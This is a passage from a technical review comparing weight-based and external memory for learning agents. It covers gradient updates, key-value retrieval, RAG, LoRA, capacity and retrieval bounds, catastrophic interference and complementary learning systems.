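# Storing Knowledge in Neural-Network Weights or in an External Memory: Trade-offs for Learning Agents

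## What it means to store knowledge in weights or in an external memory

A learning agent is a program that acts, observes what happens next and uses the result to act better later. Examples include a program that learns to play a video game and a language model that repairs software by running commands and reading their output. Most such agents contain a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training can store what the agent learns by changing the weights, so that the knowledge becomes part of the function itself. This is called weight-based, or parametric, memory. The agent can instead write a record to a separate store and search that store when a similar situation comes up, which is called external, or non-parametric, memory.

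Many systems use both weights and an external memory, but there is still a choice about where to store each new experience. That choice affects the resources needed to use the knowledge, how fast a new experience takes effect, how far it carries over to new situations, and how well it survives later learning, correction and deletion.

### How an agent acts and learns

At each step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets feedback. In reinforcement learning the feedback is a number called the reward. A common design estimates the total future reward for each action, counting later rewards for less. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally tries a random one to look for something better. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, describe two places to keep these estimates. The deep Q-network, an established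 game-playing agent, computes them from screen pixels with a neural network, so everything it learns must be stored in the weights. Their own agent looks them up in growing tables, one for each action.

A language-model agent goes through the same loop in text. The observation may be a user's request or a program's output. The action is more text, which the surrounding software (the agent harness) runs as a command or passes on as an answer. The feedback is often text too, such as an error message or a user's complaint.

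### How a gradient step changes weights

A single unit is enough to show what training does. Its input is a list of numbers k that describes a situation, and it has a list of weights w of the same length. Its output is the dot product w·k: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose the right output is v. The squared error ½(v − w·k)² measures how far off the unit is, and its gradient gives, for every weight, the direction in which the error grows. A gradient step moves the weights the opposite way:

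new w = w + η (v − w·k) k

The learning rate η sets the step size. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) discusses this update as the delta rule, which dates from 1960. In a deep network, backpropagation computes an error signal for each layer, and the layer's weights then change by the same kind of product, error times input.

The step also changes the output for any other input k′ by η (v − w·k)(k·k′). Only inputs at right angles to k, for which k·k′ is zero, keep their old output. Generalisation and interference both depend on this change. Interference is the damage that new learning does to knowledge in the same weights.

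### How a key-value store works

An external memory can store a record without an error signal. In a key-value store, each record has a key to search by and a value to return, and writing a record means adding this pair to the list. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares this to a book whose alphabetical index helps a reader find the page that holds the content. Because keys and values are separate, a designer can choose keys that make records easy to find without changing the content they return.

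Reading starts from a query q, which describes the present situation in the same format as the keys. The system scores every key by its similarity to q, for instance by the dot product q·kᵢ. A top-k read returns the k best-scoring records (k is a count here), and with k = 1 it copies the value of the nearest one. A softmax-weighted read returns a blend of all the values:

output = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(β q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β q·kⱼ)

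The coefficients αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The factor β sets how sharply they favor the best match. With a large β the best match supplies nearly the whole answer, and with β near zero the read returns a plain average. Gershman and colleagues point out that copying the best match is ideal when there is no noise, but it can turn a small disturbance in the query into a large error.

Pritzel and colleagues combine the two kinds of read. Their system finds the 50 nearest keys and averages their values, counting nearer keys more heavily. The agent stores every experience until it has 500,000 records for an action, then overwrites the record that has gone longest without being retrieved as a neighbour. A network computes the keys from the screen image and continues to learn by gradient descent. This external memory therefore still depends on the network's weights, which determine which situations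 count as similar.

### One example, stored both ways

Suppose an agent describes each situation by two numbers and has met two situations. The first has the key (1, 0) and the value 1, and the second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value −1. Both keys have length 1, so the key with the larger dot product with a query is also the one closer to it.

If the weights start at (0, 0) and training takes full steps (η = 1) on the two records in turn, the first step gives (1, 0), which recalls the first value exactly. The second step gives (0.04, −1.28), which recalls the second value exactly but lowers the recalled first value to 0.04. Another round raises the recalled first value to 0.65, and each further round cuts the remaining error to 36% of what it was. The weights converge to (1, −2), which recall both values, since 1 × 1 − 0 × 2 = 1 and 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. The table stores both records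 in two writes, without training.

Now the world changes, and the second value becomes +1. The weights still return −1 for that key, so the error is 2. One full correction step adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the weights and gives (2.2, −0.4). The second key now yields 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 1. But the first key's output has risen from 1 to 2.2, although the first situation has not changed. This shift equals the error times the overlap between the keys, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. In the table, the agent overwrites the second value without affecting the first.

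A smaller step interferes less with the first record, but the agent also learns less about the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, recall of the first key moves only to 1.12, but recall of the second key gets no further than −0.8. Pritzel and colleagues give this as one reason why deep reinforcement learning is slow. Learning rates have to stay low because high ones cause catastrophic interference. The model in the example has enough capacity for both records, since the weights (1, 0.5) would recall both current values. Alternating steps on the two records would reach those weights, but the agent would need to see the first record again, so it must have stored that record somewhere.

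With the original values, the two memories give different answers for a new key, (0.8, 0.6). The weights give 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, a blend of the two stored values. In the table, the new key's match is 0.8 with the first key and 0.96 with the second, so the table returns the second key's value, −1. The blend is the more sensible guess if value varies smoothly with the two numbers in the key, but the copy may be better if situations fall into sharp classes.

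| Query | Trained weights | Table, nearest record | Table, softmax read with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), original values | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| (0.6, 0.8), original values | −1 | −1 | −0.96 |
| (0.8, 0.6), never stored | −0.4 | −1 | −0.66 |
| (1, 0), after the correction | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8), after the correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The softmax column shows that correcting the second record can change the answer for the first key, even though the first row is untouched, because the soft read mixes some of the second value into that answer. The size of the effect depends on how sharp the match is. With β = 10 it is small, but with β = 1 the read would return only 0.20 for the first key before the correction and 1 after it.

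### Context windows, retrieval and adapters

Most current language models are transformers, which build a key-value memory as they process text. Irie and Gershman explain that a transformer's attention layers compute a key, a value and a query for each token (a word or a piece of one). The layers store the keys and values, and use the softmax read to draw on earlier tokens when processing the current one. This memory grows with the text, so designers set a maximum length, called the context window, and the model cannot use anything outside it. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites windows of 128,000 to 1 million tokens.

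In in-context learning, a model picks up a new task from examples in its context window without any change to its weights. Irie and Gershman see this as an ordinary result of training on text, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token and then receives the correct one. Practice of this form can teach many kinds of network to learn. The effect lasts only while the examples stay in the window, so an agent that needs the lesson later has to store it.

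Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) connects the context window to a much larger store. The system searches the store and copies the best matches into the window before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built their external memory from Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural encoder computed a key for each passage, and another turned the question into a query. A top-k search selected the best passages, and a language model with 400 million weights wrote the answer. The researchers trained the query encoder and the language model together. They kept the passage encoder fixed because every change to it would have required updating the index.

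They then swapped the store, without changing any weights, to test whether the model's answers would change. They asked about 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 version it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the years did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. The questions all followed one template, and about 30% of answers were wrong even with the right store, so the test is better evidence of easy updating than of accuracy. The weights contributed knowledge too. On a standard set of questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

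The way to add knowledge to a finished model's weights is fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduces both by freezing an original weight matrix W₀ and training only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx. In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, such a matrix can have 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million numbers. A correction of rank 4, in which B has four columns and A has four rows, needs about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the correction changes nothing until training begins. After training, an operator can add BA to W₀, which leaves the model as fast as before, and can later subtract it to recover the original.

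A LoRA adapter resembles an external record in that it is a small file that an operator can swap in and out. But it consists of trained weights, so two facts trained into the same adapter can interfere with each other, as the two values in the example did.

### Four measures for the comparison

Inference cost is the computation, time and storage that each use of the knowledge takes. In the example, the weights need two multiplications and one addition, however many records went into them. The table must compare the query with every key unless an index lets it skip most of them. Learning speed is the number of experiences or training steps needed before new information affects behaviour. The table needs one write, while the weights need several rounds. Generalisation is performance in situations that the agent has not stored, such as the key (0.8, 0.6). Reliability is whether the agent can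 still recall the knowledge after learning other things, and whether someone can correct or delete it without side effects.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, gave an early account of the expected trade-offs. Keeping explicit facts outside the network should limit its size, let people trace an answer to its source, and make updates easy. But a network that relies on retrieval has less need to compress information into general concepts, so it may generalise less well. The report argued for these effects but did not measure them. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, rates external stores strongest on provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and weight-based memory weakest on auditing and deletion. It adds that external memory depends heavily on how well the system builds and searches the store.

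### Where the border runs

The division is less clear in real networks than in the example, because weights can also work like a key-value store. About two-thirds of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Such a layer computes f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where f typically sets negative numbers to zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, observe that this is the softmax read without the normalisation, with the rows of K as keys and the rows of V as values.

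They examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs in each layer. For 160 sampled keys, graduate students looked at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as fragments that end in a time range or concern television shows. The values matched the keys less closely. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word was the actual next word of its key's top fragment up to 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but far below what a lookup table would achieve. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single pair in it. The layer therefore has keys and values, but its output is usually a mixture of many values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*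 (2025) later compared these pairs with the features produced by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into readable parts, and found the pairs nearly as interpretable.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply a result from the 1960s to any linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each gradient step changes the weights by an error times an input. The trained layer's output is therefore its initial output plus the sum of all past errors, each multiplied by the dot product of its input and the present one. In the worked example, the errors add up to 2.5 for the first key and −2.5 for the second, and 2.5 × (1, 0) − 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives the weights (1, −2). The key (0.8, 0.6) again yields 2.5 × 0.8 − 2.5 × 0.96 = −0.4. The trained weights are thus a key-value memory of a kind, but its values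 are accumulated errors rather than the facts 1 and −1. No one can recover the separate terms from the two weights alone. Irie and colleagues can inspect them only by recording the whole training history, which they consider impractical in ordinary use.

Fast weights also combine features of weights and an external memory. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) gave a network an extra weight matrix that changes at every time step, even after training has fixed the ordinary weights. Each step multiplies the matrix by 0.95 and adds half the outer product of the network's current activity vector with itself. Multiplying the current activity vector by this matrix is equivalent to adding up all the past ones, each weighted by how well it matches the current vector and discounted for age. After 100 steps, a stored vector has less than 1% of its original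 strength. In one test, the network processed a string of letter-digit pairs and then had to name the digit paired with a given letter. With 20 units and fast weights, its error rate was 1.81%, compared with 60.81% for a standard recurrent network of the same size.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linearised transformer attention, which omits the softmax, is equivalent to fast weights. In this form, a growing list of keys and values gives the same outputs as a matrix of fixed size. Irie and Gershman conclude that an ever-growing store is no more powerful than a fixed set of weights unless the read operation can distinguish sharply between records.

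Surveys differ on what counts as parametric or external memory. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) treats the context window as working memory, separate from both parametric and external memory. Han and colleagues count the keys and values that a transformer caches as parametric. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies memory by its interface. It calls a memory explicit if it has its own controllable operations for storage or retrieval, even when its contents are trained weights.

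A more useful test for the trade-offs is what changes when the agent stores an experience. Memory is weight-based if storage alters numbers that other experiences also use, so that storing one experience can interfere with others. It is external if storage adds or alters one record and leaves the rest alone. Jiang and colleagues similarly define agent memory as something that affects behaviour through explicit retrieval rather than weight updates. Feed-forward layers are weight-based by this test, even if their formula resembles a key-value lookup, because a gradient step on one example moves keys and values that serve many others. LoRA adapters, trainable memory layers (large key-value tables that training fills), and fast weights are also weight-based, although fast weights are short-lived. The context window holds separate records, but an agent keeps them only if its harness saves them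 to a file or database.

Parametric RAG combines storage in weights with an external memory. As *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it, the system trains a separate adapter for each document and loads the adapters that match a question. Each document's knowledge is stored in its adapter's weights, but the collection of adapters is an external memory because adding a document doesn't change the other adapters. However, when the system merges several adapters to answer one question, redundant or conflicting patterns in them cause severe interference.

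Knowledge can also be moved from an external memory into weights after it is stored, a process known as consolidation. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains a weight-based module to reproduce what a language model would predict when given retrieved text, so that the model can later answer without a search. The module can still turn the model's correct answers into wrong ones, though it did this to 21% fewer answers than a module trained to imitate a nearest-neighbour search.

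## What can be proved about capacity and the number of examples needed

A network with a fixed number of weights can hold only a limited amount of information, while an external store can keep growing. Some mathematical results make this contrast precise. Others address which combinations of records a search can return, and how many examples an agent needs before it can handle combinations it has never seen.

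### How many weights a set of facts needs

A fact in its simplest form has a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) asked how many weights a model needs to be able to learn any assignment of values to names and answer from its weights alone. Two different assignments disagree on at least one question, so no single setting of the weights can answer correctly for both. The model therefore needs at least as many possible settings as there are assignments.

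The rest is counting. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) settings. If the first attribute can take V₁ values, the second V₂ and so on, one name has V₁ × V₂ × … possible sets of values, and m names have that number raised to the power m. Taking logarithms on both sides gives

P ≥ (m / b) × (log₂ V₁ + log₂ V₂ + …)

The test data had 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. One person's four facts take 2.8 + 14.0 + 7.7 + 6.6 bits, about 31.2 in total. A million people need 31.2 million bits, which is about 1.95 million weights of 16 bits. The proof only counts the possible settings of the weights, so the limit holds for any architecture or training method.

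This is a worst-case result, however, because the model must be able to store any possible assignment. Facts that follow a pattern take fewer bits. As Houliston and colleagues made people's birthplaces, addresses and occupations depend more on their family names, the models needed fewer weights to recall these facts.

### A model that looks facts up

The contrasting theorem is that a single transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about any database of this form if it can query the database. The number of weights it needs grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on the number of names or values.

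The proof constructs a network whose early layers identify the attribute from the question's fixed wording. The network then writes the start of a database query for that attribute, completes it with the name copied from the question, and copies the value from the database's reply into the answer. Because copying works for any string, the weights don't need to contain any names or values.

The facts still take up 31.2 bits per person, but they are stored in the database instead of the weights. The theorem assumes that the database returns the right value for every well-formed query, and that questions and answers fit in the context window. It proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

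Houliston and colleagues tested this with two-layer transformers of 2,000 to 600,000 weights, to find the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Models that answered from their weights needed about 8.1 more weights for each additional fact. A fact in this data carries 7.8 bits on average, so these models stored a little under one bit per weight.

Models with a database also needed more weights as the number of facts grew, but only up to about 1,000 facts. Below that point, they memorised answers instead of looking them up, and on new databases they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. Above it, they wrote queries that worked on databases they had never seen. A model must therefore use some of its weights to learn how to use an external memory, and in these runs that learning required a varied enough set of facts.

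Existing language models learned tool use much faster. The researchers fine-tuned six models, with 135 million to 8 billion weights, on 500 to 50,000 facts. Once the set of facts was large enough to prompt tool use, the models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, however many facts there were. They kept almost all their accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Training the facts into the weights took more steps as the number of facts grew, and it lowered HellaSwag accuracy, most in the smaller models. Training for tool use was slightly unstable, and the researchers had to stop it early to keep the models from losing other abilities.

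They attribute the damage partly to limited capacity, but their theorem can't establish that. Fifty thousand of these facts come to about 390,000 bits, far less than even the smallest model can hold, unless earlier training had already filled it. Interference from the weight changes themselves, as in the two-weight example, is at least as likely a cause.

### How many bits a weight holds in practice

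The counting bound allows a 16-bit weight to hold 16 bits of facts, but trained networks hold far less per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They generated these details at random, so they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must hold to reach its measured accuracy.

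After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per weight across a wide range of sizes and architectures. They could also use this knowledge to answer questions, so they had done more than memorise sentences. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which is more than the researchers' estimate of the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

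The amount of knowledge a network retains depends heavily on repetition and on what else is in the training data. An agent rarely meets the same fact 1,000 times, and with 100 exposures storage fell to 1 bit per weight. When seven of every eight training tokens came from junk text, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures and 1.3 times less at 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text shrank the reduction at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

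Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity through compression. A model that gives a string a high probability can encode it in few bits, so the bits saved on a training string measure how much of it the model has memorised. They trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to generalise from, and enlarged the dataset until the total number of bits memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits did not add capacity.

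| Source | What the model stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, weights reduced to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| Houliston and colleagues | Four facts per person, 95% recall | just under 1 |
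| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random labels | 0.78 |

The figures depend on the task, the training and the way of counting, so no single constant converts a model's size into its capacity. Each figure is also only an amount that some network managed to store. Such a maximum is not an upper limit for the architecture, as *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* points out about its own result. Estimates for real knowledge vary even more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data.

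Limited capacity can also help. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, the models stored less about each passage and began to do better on new text.

### What a LoRA adapter can hold

An agent that stores new experience in weights often trains an adapter rather than the whole model. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, measured how accurately an adapter can reproduce a text. They used two models with 8 billion weights each, and varied the length of the text and the rank of the adapter, which sets its size. Some texts were ordinary prose with a share of the words replaced by random ones, and others were phone books.

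Their measure was the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The average drop in loss followed a power law:

drop in loss = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + c

Here r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text in tokens, and C, c, α and β are constants fitted to each model and kind of text. With α and β positive, a larger adapter learns more of a given text, and a given adapter learns less per token as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1, the formula accounted for at least 98% of the variation. The fit leaves out runs whose final loss was 0.69 or lower, so it describes how an adapter approaches full recall, but not the last stage of that approach.

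The cut-off of 0.69 is approximately ln 2 (0.693), the loss when the correct token has a probability of 0.5. If its probability is above 0.5, no other token can be more likely, so a model that always picks the most likely token will get it right. A loss below the cut-off is sufficient but not necessary, since a token with a probability of 0.4 is also picked if every other token has a lower probability.

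A model with a low average loss can still fail to reproduce a long text exactly, because one wrong token at a difficult position changes the context for everything after it. In one set of runs, the first error occurred at the same position in 28% of failures. Xu, Hong and colleagues therefore concentrated training on tokens that were still below the threshold. With ordinary fine-tuning, a rank-64 adapter on Llama reproduced 59.3% of phone-book entries exactly, and with one version of their method it reproduced all of them. The adapter evidently had room for entries that ordinary training had failed to store. An external memory avoids this problem because it returns the stored text itself once the search has found it.

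### What a search can return

If an external memory is large enough and its keys have a fixed length, a top-k search by dot product can't return some combinations of records, whatever the query. For example, suppose four records have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their scores for a query (x, y) are x, y, −x and −y. The search can return the first and third records as the top two only if both x and −x exceed both y and −y. This is impossible because one of x and −x is zero or less, and one of y and −y is zero or more.

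Wherever the keys are placed in d dimensions, any store with at least d + 2 records contains some combination that no query can return on its own. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions they span) overlap, so no query can score all of one group above all of the other.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller et al., 2025) bounds the number of embedding dimensions needed for any given set of search tasks. The bound depends on the sign rank of a table that marks which records are relevant to which query. Sign rank is the lowest rank of any matrix that is positive where a record is relevant and negative where it isn't.

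In theory, the limit is less severe if the agent only needs to retrieve small groups of records. If the records are numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each can have the key (t, t², t³, t⁴). For any two records i and j, the expression −(t − i)²(t − j)² is zero at those two and negative at all the others. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, this expression is the dot product of the key and a query vector that depends only on i and j. So four dimensions are enough to return any pair from a store of any size.

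But this requires far more precision than an ordinary 32-bit number provides, which is about seven significant digits. With a million records, the last entry of a key reaches 10²⁴, while the scores of a wanted and an unwanted record may differ by only 1. Weller and colleagues also found a practical limit. Even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test pairs, for each vector dimension there was a store size beyond which they could no longer return every pair. This limit applies to searches that compare one vector per record with one per query, and the exact lookup by name in the database theorem avoids it.

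A search can also return too few records. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give the example of a question whose answer depends on a chain of facts. If the chain contains more facts than the number of records the system puts into the context window, and the model can't infer the missing ones, it can't determine the answer with certainty. They note that a larger window, compression or repeated searches can remove this limit.

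### How many examples unseen combinations need

Their main theorem concerns generalisation. An agent knows k concepts, such as drugs, and has to give the right answer for any pair of them, such as how two drugs interact. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the agent has seen the answers for n of them. It can put these answers in an external memory for a frozen model to consult, or use them to train weights. The theorem addresses how large n must be for the agent to answer a share 1 − δ of all pairs correctly.

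The theorem's only assumption about the frozen model is that its accuracy on pairs missing from the store never exceeds some number a below 1, whatever examples the search supplies. This in-context accuracy covers everything the model can do with the examples, including step-by-step reasoning, so the proof allows the system to do more than look up stored pairs.

The bound for retrieval follows in two lines. The system answers at best all n stored pairs correctly, and a share a of the other N − n. Its accuracy is therefore at most

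n/N + (1 − n/N) · a

Setting this to at least 1 − δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ N · (1 − δ − a) / (1 − a)

For fixed a and δ this is a constant share of all pairs, so it grows with the square of the number of concepts.

The bound for weights comes from standard learning theory. Suppose the correct rule belongs to a known family of candidate rules. A rule that is wrong on more than a share δ of pairs agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. With M rules in the family, about (ln M + ln(1/β))/δ examples are enough to eliminate all the bad ones with confidence 1 − β. For larger families, a measure of complexity d takes the place of ln M. It is, roughly, the largest number of examples on which the family can produce every pattern of answers. Xu, Dai and Zhang use the bound

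n = O( (d · ln(1/δ) + ln(1/β)) / δ )

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The number of pairs doesn't appear in it. Retrieval has to cover the pairs, while the weight learner only has to narrow down the rules.

Suppose the in-context accuracy is 0.6, the target 0.9 and the confidence 0.95. The store must then contain (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 75%, of the pairs. For the weights, suppose the complexity equals the number of concepts and the unknown constant is 1.

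| Memory and in-context accuracy | 100 concepts (4,950 pairs) | 1,000 concepts (499,500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, accuracy 0.6 | 3,713 | 374,625 |
| Retrieval, accuracy 0.8 | 2,475 | 249,750 |
| Retrieval, accuracy 0.89 | 450 | 45,410 |
| Retrieval, accuracy 0.9 or more | no bound | no bound |
| Weights, constant set to 1 | 2,333 | 23,056 |

With ten times as many concepts, retrieval needs about 101 times as many examples and weights need about 10 times as many. The table shows only this growth, and can't be used to judge reliably which memory needs fewer examples at a given size. If the constant in the weight bound were 2, the bound for 100 concepts would be 4,665 examples, more than retrieval needs in the first row. But the retrieval figures count only distinct pairs. If experiences arrive at random and can repeat, covering 75% of 4,950 pairs takes about 6,900 experiences.

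### How far the theorem reaches

The retrieval bound shrinks as the in-context accuracy approaches the target, as the table shows, and disappears once the accuracy reaches it. The theorem treats this accuracy as a fixed ceiling, but in a real agent it may rise as the store grows, because a search through more records can find more helpful examples. Accuracy measured on a small store may therefore not hold for a large one.

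Another difficulty is that part of the advantage for weights comes from giving a head start only to the learner that stores knowledge in its weights. In Xu, Dai and Zhang's illustration of the theorem, concepts are whole numbers, and the answer for two of them is the remainder when their product plus a secret constant is divided by a prime p. Suppose p = 101 and the answer for 7 and 12 is 90. Since 7 × 12 = 84, the constant is 6, and the answer for every other pair follows. A learner that already knows the form of the rule therefore needs only one example. But a frozen model with the same formula in its context window, one retrieved example and a calculator can do the same sum. The paper's gap assumes that the frozen model is bad at such arithmetic.

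The advantage disappears when each pair's answer is independent of the others, because there is then no rule to find and the complexity equals the number of pairs. For 100 concepts, the weight bound is then about 114,000 examples, far more than the 4,950 pairs that exist, so a table is the better choice.

The theorem also guarantees success only for "an appropriate learner", and fine-tuning may not be one. Xu, Hong and colleagues trained adapters on 500 examples of the rule 3x + 5y + 7, with x and y between 1 and 30. Three suitable examples are enough to determine such a rule. At rank 16, adapters trained with ordinary fine-tuning recalled every training example tested but got only 41% of unseen pairs right. The researchers' improved method reached 54%.

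The proof does not fully support a corollary in the paper, which states that the weight learner reaches the target accuracy on unseen pairs. The theorem guarantees that accuracy only over all pairs together. A learner that has memorised 2,333 of 4,950 pairs can make all 495 of its permitted errors on the remaining 2,617, which would be an error rate of 19% on unseen pairs, where the corollary allows 10%.

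The paper's original abstract claimed an unconditional ceiling on generalisation. The revised abstract makes the gap conditional on measured in-context accuracy and adds that the result "abstains when contextual inference already reaches the target". One passage in the revised text still argues that retrieval cannot supply the rule for a new combination "regardless of window size", although the remarks on the theorem accept that better retrieval, or a rule worked out in context, can raise accuracy substantially. The proof supports only the conditional version, which is also a firmer basis for the paper's proposal to combine both memories in one agent.

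The revision also corrects an argument for the assumption itself. The earlier version argued that because a few examples in the context window can't identify the correct rule among many, accuracy on unseen pairs must stay below a fixed level. That doesn't follow, since two different rules can agree on almost every pair. With 100 concepts and 10 examples in the window, the minimum average error that the corrected argument can prove is at most 1 in 4,940, which is compatible with 99.98% accuracy. Proving a larger minimum requires candidate rules that differ on a substantial share of pairs. Where nobody can show that they do, in-context accuracy has to be measured on held-out pairs.

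## Learning speed in brains and in game-playing agents

The generalisation theorem concerns one aspect of learning speed, the total number of examples an agent needs. Research on brains and game-playing agents addresses another, how soon a single experience begins to improve behaviour.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the main obstacle to fast learning in weights in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a small network on one list of items, such as simple addition problems, until it had learned them, and then trained it on a second list. As the network learned the second list, it lost the first. People also forget some of a first list when they learn a second, but much more gradually.

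Gershman and colleagues reproduced the effect with images. Their network had 64 hidden units and four output labels, two for each task. It first learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 99% accuracy on new images. It then learned to tell T-shirts from trousers without seeing any more digits. Its accuracy reached 95% on clothing but fell to 9% on digits. Random guessing among the four labels would be right 25% of the time, so the network had probably begun to give most digits a clothing label.

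The researchers then restored the network's ability to recognise digits without retraining it. Because trained weights are a sum of updates, they could do this by multiplying the updates from the digit task by a large enough common factor. The information had therefore survived in the weights even while the network could not use it. But this repair requires a way to separate the digit updates from the clothing updates, such as a copy of the weights saved between the two tasks, and an agent with such a copy could go back to it instead.

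### A fast store and a slow learner

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the brain avoids the problem by learning in two places. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, records a new experience quickly. It later reactivates the experience in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where each reactivation changes the connections a little. Long-term memory builds up from these small changes.

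Network models explain why the neocortex should learn slowly. A network can find the structure that many items share if it learns them gradually, alternating among them. This alternation requires a record of the earlier items, as in the two-weight example. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus keeps that record.

The theory accounts for why damage to the hippocampal system disrupts memory of recent events but leaves remote memories intact. McClelland and colleagues would expect this pattern if older memories no longer depended on the hippocampus. Semantic dementia, in which parts of the cortex degenerate, produces a roughly opposite pattern. Gershman and colleagues note that these patients lose much of their knowledge of what things mean, while their recognition of recent experiences stays relatively intact.

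Gershman and colleagues discuss an experiment by Winocur and colleagues on the role of the hippocampus in memory. Rats received a shock in one enclosure. A day later they froze in fear there but not in a different enclosure, and a week later they froze in both. A brief return to the first enclosure made the fear specific again, but not in rats with hippocampal damage. This suggests that the detailed memory was still there and that the rats needed the hippocampus to retrieve it. Without the reminder result, the spread of fear could have meant that the memory had moved to the cortex and lost its detail.

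O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* how the hippocampus can learn fast without severe interference. Far fewer of its cells fire at once than in the neocortex, which reduces the overlap between memories. If 5% of 2,000 cells fire for each experience, two unrelated experiences activate 100 cells each and share about five. If half the cells fire, they activate 1,000 each and share about 500. A store with sparse activity can therefore make large weight changes for a new memory with little damage to older ones.

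Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory in *What Learning Systems Do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016). In their version, the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge, and the hippocampus can support some generalisation by reactivating several related episodes together. Learning speed therefore depends partly on the content, not only on which store receives it. The paper also compares the hippocampus to the replay buffer of the deep Q-network, a list of recent experiences from which the agent draws random samples to train its weights. In this comparison, which Pritzel and colleagues cite, the buffer's samples correspond to the replay of episodes during sleep.

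### When consolidation harms generalisation

Experiments show that some memories depend on the hippocampus permanently. If replay always improved the cortex, the brain would have reason to transfer these memories too. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that a memory should move to the cortex only to the extent that this improves predictions about new situations.

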